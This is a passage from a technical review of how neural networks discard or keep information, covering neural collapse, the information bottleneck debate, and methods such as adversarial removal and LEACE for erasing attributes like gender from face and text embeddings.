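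It is also unclear how often normal training lasts long enough to cause collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, either in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA and on photos of birds or in BERT trained on two text datasets. For networks trained without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a weaker definition that requires collapse only along the directions that a decision depends on. A network that meets this definition could separate classes well and still represent pose in other directions.

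### The choice of loss

Collapse is a matter of degree, and the loss function affects the degree. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

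where the numerator is the average cosine distance between embeddings of the same class and the denominator is the average over all embeddings. A value of 1 means complete collapse. Then they froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the embeddings for eight other tasks. The table gives the results for five of the losses, with two of the tasks, recognising dishes and models of car.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Dishes, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
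|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (ordinary classification) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Across all nine losses, those that separated the classes more tended to give lower average accuracy on the other tasks (rank correlation −0.93). Pet photos were a partial exception, since accuracy on them improved with slightly more separation than softmax gives. But 25 of the 37 breeds in that collection are also ImageNet classes, so the network had already been trained to tell those breeds apart.

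The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also tested one of them, cosine softmax, changing only its temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet, the training task, stayed at about 77.6% while class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770. Accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, so the network lost information about cars without improving at the task it was trained on.

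ArcFace, a loss used in face recognition, is a cosine softmax with a margin. Its scale of 64 corresponds to a temperature of 1/64, or about 0.016. This is close to 0.01, the lowest temperature Kornblith and colleagues tested, where class separation was weakest (0.236) and frozen embeddings did best on almost every other task. They did not test margins, which should increase separation, so the comparison with ArcFace is only suggestive.

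The last column of the table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, in which all the weights train on the new task. It was almost the same for every loss. Measured with CKA, networks trained with different losses were very similar except in roughly the last third of their layers. The earlier layers apparently kept most of what the last layer lost, although the networks could also have relearned some of it during fine-tuning.

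The low scores also don't prove that the last layer had lost the information. The linear classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes small differences between embeddings hard to exploit. Classifiers that copy the label of the nearest embeddings also scored lower on cars with squared error (9.1%) than with softmax (28.9%), but a stronger probe might have recovered more information.

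Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks from an encoder that resists collapse followed by a module that encourages it. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and probed both parts on eight other image datasets. For a VGG17, the average error was 41.9% from the encoder (NC₁ of 2.18) and 66.4% from the collapsed module (NC₁ of 0.39). A ResNet-18 and a small transformer showed the same pattern. The two parts also differ in depth, so these figures don't isolate the effect of collapse. Comparing two versions of the VGG17's encoder avoids that problem. Replacing one method of normalising its layers with another raised NC₁ from 1.40 to 2.18 and cut the error from 52.0% to 41.9%, although the change may also have helped transfer in other ways.

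### Class collapse in contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning trains embeddings without a classifier. Its loss pulls together examples with the same label and pushes apart examples with different labels. FaceNet's triplet loss is similar, but it stops pulling once a photo is closer to another photo of the same person than to a photo of someone else by a set margin.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, used this method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 group labels. During training, they tested how well a linear probe could identify the 100 original classes. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, to around 80% for some classes, and then fell. Accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. By the end, the probe identified 26.1% of the original classes correctly. Each group contains five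 classes, so guessing within the correct group would score 20%. The network had learned to distinguish classes within a group and then lost nearly all of those distinctions, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

Xue and colleagues analysed a simple linear model and proved that every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all training examples of a class the same embedding. Some of those solutions still separate subclasses in new examples, so the loss alone does not force the model to lose that distinction. The solution with the smallest weights does lose it, and they conjecture that standard training tends to find simple solutions of that kind. Their proof does not cover how training reaches these solutions.

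Adding a second training signal reduces how much information is lost. When Xue and colleagues added a term that treats only altered copies of the same image as matching, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. That term rewards the network for distinguishing images within a class. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which similar combinations improved transfer. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives guidelines for designing the loss so that the variance within classes does not vanish.

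### What augmentation removes and protects

Augmentation means making altered copies of training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them. A loss that pulls two copies' vectors together rewards the encoder for ignoring whatever differs between the copies. If the encoder gave every recoloured copy of a photo exactly the same vector, that vector would carry no information about the recolouring. Identity training has much the same effect, with different photos of one person in place of the altered copies.

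Augmentation can also affect whether an encoder learns properties that the alterations leave unchanged. In contrastive training without labels, the encoder has to distinguish each image from all others, and it can use any property that survives the alterations to do so. Xue and colleagues describe handwritten digits placed on colourful photographs. If the alterations do not change the colours, the encoder can match copies by their backgrounds and may fail to learn the digits. They proved for their linear model that the solution with the smallest weights can omit the digit entirely, however many dimensions the embedding has.

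When the embedding is too small, making it larger can help. Xue and colleagues added a distracting random bit to each CIFAR-100 image and trained networks of different widths without labels. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% for the narrowest network to 38.5% for the widest. The wider networks also had more capacity in their other layers, so the size of the embedding may not explain the whole gain.

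Augmentation trains a network to ignore whatever the engineers chose to vary. It does not necessarily reduce variation within classes overall. Kornblith and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on ImageNet without changing class separation much, and Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse without any augmentation.

### The information bottleneck dispute

A broader claim is that training compresses in general. It draws on the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. A good representation *Z* of an input *X* keeps what predicts the label *Y* and as little else as possible, which means minimising

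$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where β sets how much information about the label is worth. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated both quantities during training and reported two phases, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) recounts. At first, the information about both the input and the label increased. Then the information about the input decreased, although the loss had no term that rewarded this. They argued that the compression explains why deep networks work well on new data.

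Saxe and colleagues objected that the second phase depends on the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its weighted sum. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), they saw compression only with functions that level off, such as tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. The way experimenters estimate information can explain this. Suppose they sort outputs into bins and count the bins in use. As the weights grow, more of a tanh unit's outputs land in the bins next to −1 and 1, so the estimate falls even if the outputs still differ slightly. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no upper limit near which outputs can collect. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), Saxe and colleagues also showed that deep linear networks can generalise without compression.

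Supporters of the original claim replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly (quoted in *Information Bottleneck*, 2021). *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that found compression in ReLU networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. But mutual information with the input is badly defined in a deterministic network with continuous outputs. It can be infinite, so any finite estimate depends on the bins or noise that the experimenter adds.

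The dispute has moved towards geometry. When an estimate falls, embeddings of the same class have usually drawn together, which is also the first part of neural collapse. Sakamoto and Sato's upper limit connects the two, and they also derived how long each stage takes. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a penalty on large weights, the numbers of steps needed to fit the training data and to collapse the classes grow as

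$$\tau_{\text{fit}} \sim \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}, \qquad \tau_{\text{collapse}} \sim \frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}$$

where the two ε are the target values for the loss and the spread. If the weight decay is ten times weaker, the second estimate is ten times longer. The proof assumes squared-error loss and a particular type of network. In experiments on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay did bring both collapse and the drop in estimated information forward. Some of the information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, but a separate measure of dependence gave the same trend.

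The evidence supports compression under some conditions, including long training with weight decay, but not as a general law of training. Even where compression occurs, the small differences that remain may be readable, as they were in Yang and colleagues' merged classes.

### Features that barely move

Networks also differ in how far training takes their features from the random start. If the weights θ change only slightly from their initial values, the output is approximately linear in the change:

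$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

In the lazy, or kernel, regime, many tiny weight changes add up to the right output, while the hidden layers compute nearly the same features as before training. This regime is typical of extremely wide networks and of networks that start with large weights. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden layers' features change substantially.

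Lazy training should discard less, because the random features of a wide network preserve much of the input. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that one can reconstruct the input almost perfectly from a wide network at the start of training. It cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, a random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to (log *n*)/ε² can keep all distances between *n* points within a factor of 1 ± ε. Going from a thousand points to a million therefore only doubles the dimensions needed. In line with this, *Information Bottleneck* mentions an analysis of infinitely wide networks that found no compression phase.

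Training in the rich regime can discard some information and make the rest easier to decode, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. A lazy network might therefore retain more information about a face but make gender harder to decode with a linear probe.

Some networks may go through both regimes. Sakamoto and Sato trained a network to classify digits, starting with weights eight times the usual size. It fitted the training digits long before it did well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. The spread within classes shrank as accuracy on new digits improved. Other researchers explain grokking as a switch from the lazy regime to the rich one. If they are right, such a network fits its training data first and discards detail later.

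### Face networks and object networks

A network can retain information but use it poorly. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained to recognise faces with networks trained to recognise objects. Each kind did poorly on the other's task. Networks trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required it.

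The embeddings may still have held some information about the other task despite the poor results on it. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a network trained on objects after researchers removed the images containing faces. The researchers conclude that features learned from objects are enough for the basic functions of face recognition, and that training on faces probably refines them. Basic recognition can still fall well short of what a network trained on faces achieves, so the two studies are compatible.

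Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, tested networks on images of objects that people readily see as faces. Networks whose training included sorting objects into categories represented these images in a more human-like way than networks trained without that task.

The networks that Dobs and colleagues compared differed in both their training images and their objectives. A network trained only on faces may lack features for chairs because its training images contained no chairs, rather than because its objective led it to discard those features. Training one network to identify people and another to identify objects, using the same photos containing both, would distinguish between these explanations.

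### Conditions that favour discarding

Collapse can remove more information when there are few classes. An exactly collapsed embedding holds at most 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes and 16.4 bits for ArcFace's 85,000 people. The symmetrical arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed also needs at least *C* − 1 dimensions for *C* classes, so embeddings of 85,000 people cannot form it in 512 dimensions. But having few classes is not enough to guarantee that other information is lost, since Song and Shmatikov's two-class gender networks still revealed race.

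Long training makes a network more likely to discard information if the loss keeps pulling examples of a class together. Xue and colleagues' network stopped distinguishing subclasses only after about 200 passes through the data. But Kornblith and colleagues found that with ordinary softmax on ImageNet, class separation peaked early and then declined, so more training does not always pull examples of a class closer together.

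The last layer loses the most information, and face recognition systems usually take their embeddings from it. An engineer who wants to reuse a network for other tasks can take an earlier layer instead. An attacker can do the same with access to the whole network, but not with stolen templates alone.

Strong augmentation trains a network to ignore whatever the augmentation varies, and differences among the training photos can do the same. This may be why Leroy and colleagues found face encoders more invariant to contrast and illumination than to head angle and age. Contrast and illumination change between almost any two photos of a person, but many people in a photo collection appear mostly from the front and over only a few years, so identity training may give an encoder fewer examples from which to learn to ignore head angle and age.

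## Removing an attribute by training against an adversary

Ordinary training discards an attribute only as a side effect. To remove a particular attribute, such as gender, engineers can add a term to the loss that penalises the encoder for revealing it. In the usual method, called adversarial removal, they measure how much the embeddings reveal by training a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute while the encoder is still learning.

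### The minimax game

Let *x* be an input, *y* its task label and *s* the attribute to remove. An encoder *E* and a task classifier *C* train against a rival *D*. As Song and Shmatikov write it, the objective is

$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\log D(s\mid E(x)) - \log C(y\mid E(x))\right]$$

The first term depends on the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct attribute. The adversary is trained to raise this probability, and the encoder is trained to lower it. The second term is the task loss, and γ sets how heavily removal is weighted relative to the task.

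Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the formula evaluates each encoder against the best possible adversary for it. Finding that adversary after every small change to the encoder would take far too long, so in practice the two networks train together, and each encoder update uses the current adversary.

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used this procedure for another purpose. They wanted a network trained on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as real photographs, so they trained the adversary to tell the two kinds apart. Others later trained the adversary to predict gender or race instead.

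In one training step, a batch of inputs passes through the encoder, and both classifiers receive the embeddings. Each classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce its own loss. The encoder's weights θ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{rival}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where μ is the learning rate and λ does the job of γ. Suppose that raising one encoder weight would increase the task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the rival's loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ at 1, the bracket is 0.2, so the weight goes down, though by less than the task alone would demand. With λ at 2, the bracket is −0.1 and the weight goes up, which hurts the task in order to confuse the rival.

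Standard software does not subtract one gradient from another in this way. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients flowing back through it by −λ, so the adversary learns normally while the encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss.

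### Making the rival uncertain

An encoder trained only to lower the probability that an adversary assigns to the correct answer can make the adversary confidently wrong. If the adversary gets gender wrong every time, anyone can reverse its answers and be right every time. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives an example with three possible answers, the first of which is correct. An adversary that assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 has the same loss as one that assigns 0.33 to each, but the uneven prediction still carries information.

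They therefore trained the encoder to maximise the rival's uncertainty. The rival keeps its usual loss, while the encoder and task classifier minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(D(s\mid E(x))\,\|\,U\big)$$

*U* gives every answer the same probability, and the KL divergence measures how far the adversary's prediction is from *U*. The encoder's update no longer depends on the correct attribute, so it can also use images without attribute labels.

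The uncertainty objective may also make training more stable. Roy and Boddeti tested a model with one weight each for the encoder, task classifier and adversary, and held the task classifier's weight at zero. The other two weights converged under the uncertainty objective, whereas in the ordinary game they circled the solution without reaching it.

On photos of 38 people lit from five directions, a classifier trained afterwards identified the lighting direction with 40% accuracy, compared with 57% for the ordinary adversarial game. Both methods identified the person with 89% accuracy. But the 57% baseline seems to come from an earlier paper, so the classifiers used to test the two methods may not have been equally strong.

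### Penalising the information directly

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) replaced the adversary with a loss term for the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network, but a network can minimise an upper bound on it.

An encoder sees only the input, so once the input is known, the attribute tells us nothing more about the embedding. It follows that *I*(*Z*;*S*) = *I*(*Z*;*X*) − *I*(*Z*;*X* | *S*). Replacing the last term with the performance of a decoder *p*, which rebuilds the input from the embedding and the attribute, gives

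$$I(Z;S) \le I(Z;X) - H(X\mid S) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x\mid z,s)\right]$$

The first term penalizes the encoder for all information it keeps about the input, and the last rewards it for whatever helps the decoder. Since the decoder already receives the attribute, storing it in the embedding adds to the penalty without helping the decoder.

A rival gives a limit on the other side:

$$I(Z;S) \ge H(S) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log D(s\mid z)\right]$$

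If half the people have an attribute, an adversary that always answers "50%" makes the right-hand side zero. A lower limit of zero, like a failed probe, is no evidence that the information is gone. An encoder trained against an adversary lowers this limit, which it can do either by removing the attribute or by making it hard for that adversary to find.

The upper limit avoids that problem, but it cannot be used to confirm that the attribute has been removed. One of its terms, *H*(*X* | *S*), the uncertainty about the input given the attribute, is an unknown constant. It can be ignored during training because it does not depend on the encoder, but without it nobody can calculate how much information remains. Moyer and colleagues also had to approximate the first term from batches of examples.

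### Why a rival at chance proves little

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much information about an attribute an adversary can fail to detect. They trained a network to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using emojis as labels, and tried to remove information about the author's race from its representation. The race labels were predictions based on authors' locations and words. The 166,000 training tweets were split evenly by race label and by sentiment, so guessing either one would be right 50% of the time.

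During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there; it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0%, or 59.7% with another 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the removal.

The test was repeated on other attributes, using networks trained to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% every time.

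| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment network, but only about a sixth of the advantage for gender. A developer who looked only at the adversary's performance would have concluded that all four attempts had fully succeeded.

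One possible explanation is that the encoder overfit, hiding the attribute in its training tweets but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still readable in the training tweets too. A more likely reason is that the adversary trains on the output of an encoder that keeps changing in response to it, whereas the new classifier trains on fixed embeddings.

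How much of an attribute appears to remain also depends on the strength of the classifier used to test for it. Moyer and colleagues used census records of about 45,000 people to predict income while hiding gender. After applying an earlier adversarial method, they trained a new classifier that predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Roy and Boddeti list only 67.7% for the same method and dataset, which would suggest almost perfect removal. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that the method's inventors had reported, and Song and Shmatikov point out that the inventors had tested it with logistic regression, a linear classifier weaker than the adversary used in training. With the information penalty, the new classifier's accuracy was 77.6%, and income predictions were slightly more accurate than with the adversarial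 method (84.2% against 83.1%).

A weak test can be just as misleading when the attribute was removed without an adversary. *VoxGuard* (2025) examined speech that software had altered to conceal the speaker. Comparing embeddings by similarity gave mostly random results for accent and gender, but classifiers trained to detect each attribute did so almost perfectly in one of the two test conditions.

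*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) concludes that, in practice, the adversary must continue training after the encoder is frozen. Training new adversaries from scratch, with several architectures, is safer still, because the old one may be stuck relying on a pattern that the encoder no longer produces.

### Removal from seven networks

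Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial removal to all seven of their overlearning networks, and the information penalty only to the five that do not process text. They then trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the last hidden layer. Each cell below gives the accuracy with no removal, adversarial removal and the information penalty, in that order.

| Task; attribute to remove | Task accuracy (%) | Attribute accuracy (%) | Guessing the attribute (%) |
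|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; which of 500 people | 98.8, 97.9, 97.7 | 33.7, 30.2, 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Gender; race | 90.4, 90.2, 88.2 | 62.2, 53.3, 53.3 | 42.5 |
| Indoors or outdoors; type of scene | 91.4, 90.8, 89.8 | 31.0, 12.6, 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Mortality index; age range | 84.3, 80.2, 82.6 | 32.5, 32.0, 26.6 | 16.0 |
| Age of a tweet's author; which author | 76.2, 58.0, not tested | 38.5, 34.3, not tested | 6.9 |
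| Score of a review; which author | 57.8, 56.8, not tested | 33.1, 27.3, not tested | 15.9 |
| Identity; whether two heads share a photo | 77.3, 52.0, 29.6 | 88.0, 70.0, 82.0 | 68.5 |

Adversarial removal hardly changed how well identity could be recovered from the first gender network. With the medical records, it lowered task performance by four points and leakage by half a point. The last row is the only case in which it reduced recovery of the attribute to near chance, but the network's performance at recognising people also fell by a third.

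Song and Shmatikov suspect that some tasks cannot be learned without overlearning, but telling indoor from outdoor scenes may not be one of them. With the information penalty, accuracy on that task fell by less than two points, and a new classifier identified the type of scene correctly only 2.3% of the time. Knowing only whether a scene is indoors or outdoors would give roughly the same accuracy, so the classifier could extract almost nothing else from the embedding.

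Stronger penalties did not prevent the leakage. Raising γ made two of the networks worse at their task and reduced leakage slightly or not at all. In two others, it made race and review authorship easier to predict. Raising the weight of the information penalty stopped three networks from learning their task, again without reducing leakage. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the decoder's loss had come to dominate the other loss terms, so the embedding kept information about the input.

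They also found a way to recover some of the information about race that adversarial removal had hidden. An attacker with labelled photos of other people first trains a separate network to predict race from the photos. The attacker then runs the same photos through the treated encoder and trains a small network to convert each treated embedding into the separate network's vector for that photo. Finally, the attacker trains a classifier to predict race from the converted vectors.

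On the race task, this raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%, recovering about two thirds of what removal had taken away. Scene accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. The conversion uses only the treated embedding, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have added information about a new photo. The first attack had simply failed to find it. Against the information penalty, the same method gained only 1.0 and 0.8 points on these two tasks. (For identity after adversarial removal, the published gain does not match the accuracies before and after recovery, so that result is unusable.)

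### How attributes survive

The encoder can move information about the attribute to a part of the embedding that the adversary no longer uses. *PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen even with several adversaries. Suppose all the gender information lies along one set of directions, A, and every adversary learns to predict gender from A. The encoder then moves the information to another set, B. Once the adversaries have all retrained on B and forgotten A, the encoder can move the information back to A without penalty. The adversaries may perform badly after each move even though the embeddings never lose the information.

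An encoder may also hide an attribute from linear classifiers while nonlinear ones can still detect it. In speaker recognition, *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) found that gradient reversal reduced gender leakage mainly for linear probes, had little effect on age or accent, and made speaker verification worse. The researchers infer that verification depends heavily on gender, but adversarial training could have disrupted the embeddings in other ways. Repeating the training with randomly assigned attributes would show how much of the damage comes from the training itself.

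Adversarial training is also weak at removing rare clues. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders, then compared tweets whose race label new classifiers predicted consistently with tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. Words found only in the consistently predicted tweets were rarer. An encoder has few chances to learn to hide a word that is typical of one racial group but seldom occurs.

Removing an attribute from the last layer can leave earlier layers almost unchanged. Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial removal to different layers of a network trained to predict gender, then fine-tuned it to identify people. After full-strength removal from only the last hidden layer, a network built on the third layer still identified people 5.6 points better than one trained from scratch. Removal from the first layer at half strength nearly eliminated this advantage and lowered gender accuracy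 by 1.7 points. At full strength, it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to chance level. Removal from an early layer can therefore work, but the range of suitable strengths may be narrow.

An adversary can only learn attributes that someone has identified and labelled, and it needs examples of each value. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers revealed race even though they were trained on photos of people of a single race. Adversarial removal could not have prevented this, because every training photo had the same race label and the adversary would have had nothing to distinguish.

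### Stronger and more persistent rivals

Elazar and Goldberg found that a larger adversary helped only in some cases. Increasing the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 cut the new classifier's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units worked best (54.3%), but with 5,000 the accuracy rose to 60.2%, higher than with no removal. Giving the adversary more weight in the loss also had unpredictable effects, and at five times the normal weight the sentiment network learned nothing.

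They also trained several adversaries at once, starting from different random weights, hoping that each would find a different clue. Using five adversaries lowered accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the network could not learn its main task. Restarting a single adversary every few passes brought no further improvement.

PASS takes finished embeddings from a face recognition network and trains one additional layer to reduce them from 512 numbers to 256, so the original network does not need retraining. The new layer learns to identify people while making several gender classifiers uncertain. At each step, the loss uses only the most confident classifier. Only one classifier is then retrained, while the others stay frozen. If the layer changes how it encodes gender, a frozen classifier still detects the old encoding, which discourages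 the layer from returning to it.

Dhar and colleagues trained PASS on ArcFace embeddings with three adversaries, then tested how well a new classifier could predict gender, using equal numbers of men and women. The classifier's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 73.7%, while the true match rate at the strictest of three thresholds fell from 92.9% to 91.9%. When all three adversaries were retrained at every step, gender accuracy fell only to 81.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from keeping some of them frozen. A version trained to remove gender and skin tone together lowered gender accuracy to 68.4% and the true match rate to 88.1%.

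Three adversaries can detect only a few of the encoder's earlier ways of representing gender, since each adversary eventually has to retrain and loses its ability to detect the old one. An encoder that moved gender through more than three sets of directions could in principle still avoid detection.

The test may also have been too easy to pass. Terhörst and colleagues' probe predicted gender from ArcFace embeddings with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA, far above the 82.1% that Dhar and colleagues measured before applying PASS. Dhar and colleagues' test photos may be harder, or their probe may be weaker, in which case a better probe might also find more gender information after the removal. Their description also leaves open whether photos of the same person appear in both the training and test data. If so, the scores would partly measure how well the probe recognizes individual people.

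Completely removing a permanent attribute such as gender must reduce recognition accuracy somewhat, however good the adversary is. Suppressing a transient attribute does not necessarily reduce accuracy and could even improve it.

### When suppression helps recognition

In March 2026, Dias, Pinto and colleagues tested this on about 252,000 labelled face photos in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*. They trained an encoder on identity labels with a loss similar to ArcFace's. They grouped 19 other attributes by region: eyes, mouth, nose, hair, and accessories (hats and earrings). For each region, they could train the encoder to predict the attributes or, with a gradient reversal layer, to suppress them. The suppression loss had a weight of 2, and the prediction loss had a weight of 5.

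They averaged verification accuracy, the share of photo pairs correctly judged to show the same person or different people, over five tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13% |
| Also predict eyes, mouth and nose | 84.66% |
| Also predict these and suppress accessories | 84.74% |
| Also predict these and suppress hair | 84.04% |

Suppressing accessories improved the average by only 0.08 points. Most of the gain over identity training came from predicting the other attributes. Suppression improved the results on three of the five tests and made them slightly worse on the other two. Dias and colleagues give no error range for the average, so the benefit could be due to chance. They also did not test suppression without the added prediction tasks.

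Suppressing hair lowered accuracy by 0.62 points. Dias and colleagues attribute this to people in the collection having much the same hair from photo to photo. To check this, they trained classifiers to match people using only the attribute labels. Hair labels gave 79.8% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. But the labels for hats and earrings gave 75.1%, so even accessories carried some information about identity in these photos.

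The study does not report how well a new probe could predict hats or earrings after suppression. It therefore provides no evidence that gradient reversal removed these attributes from the embeddings, and only weak evidence that suppressing an attribute can help recognition.

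## Erasing or encrypting attributes, and what it costs in recognition

An operator that retrains its face encoder has to enrol everyone again, because the old templates no longer match the new ones. Many attribute-removal methods therefore leave the trained network unchanged and modify only the embeddings it produces.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method behind the amnesic probing of BERT. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier's score depends only on how far an embedding *x* extends along one direction, its weight vector *w*, so the method deletes that component:

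$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The classifier now gives every embedding the same score. The method repeats this with new classifiers until one does no better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension if the attribute has two values.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender from word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 rounds of erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network was still right 85.0% of the time. The initial 100% means little, because the labels came from each word's position along the line between "he" and "she" in the same space.

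Dozens of rounds may also be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, deleted only the direction that connects the two groups' average vectors. This single step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less. However, the iterative method scored better on one standard test of gender bias.

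### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. The result holds for all convex losses, including the log-loss used to train most classifiers. With such a loss, a linear classifier can do no better than it would if each embedding were replaced by its group's average. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then make the same prediction for every group.

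Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average embedding. The matrix *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that then correlate with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values the formula usually simplifies to

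$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction is a linear estimate of which group *x* belongs to, and the formula moves *x* by that amount along the line joining the averages.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict the person's gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

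They also reran the amnesic test for part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still let a linear classifier do better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing part of speech with LEACE had little effect on BERT's word predictions before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11, whereas nullspace projection had its largest effect in layer 6. This is further evidence that the original amnesic experiments deleted unrelated information.

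### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. First let the attribute be the sign of *x*₁. The group with positive *x*₁ has its average at (0.8, 0) and the other group at (−0.8, 0), so δ is (1.6, 0). The covariance matrix is the identity, and LEACE gives

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (0,\; x_2)$$

No classifier, linear or not, can recover the attribute from *x*₂, because *x*₂ is independent of *x*₁. But the erasure also removes the size of *x*₁, which carried no information about its sign.

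Now let the attribute be the sign of the product *x*₁*x*₂, a continuous version of the earlier glasses example. One group occupies the top right and bottom left quarters of the plane, and the other group occupies the remaining two. Both averages are at (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing:

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; x_2)$$

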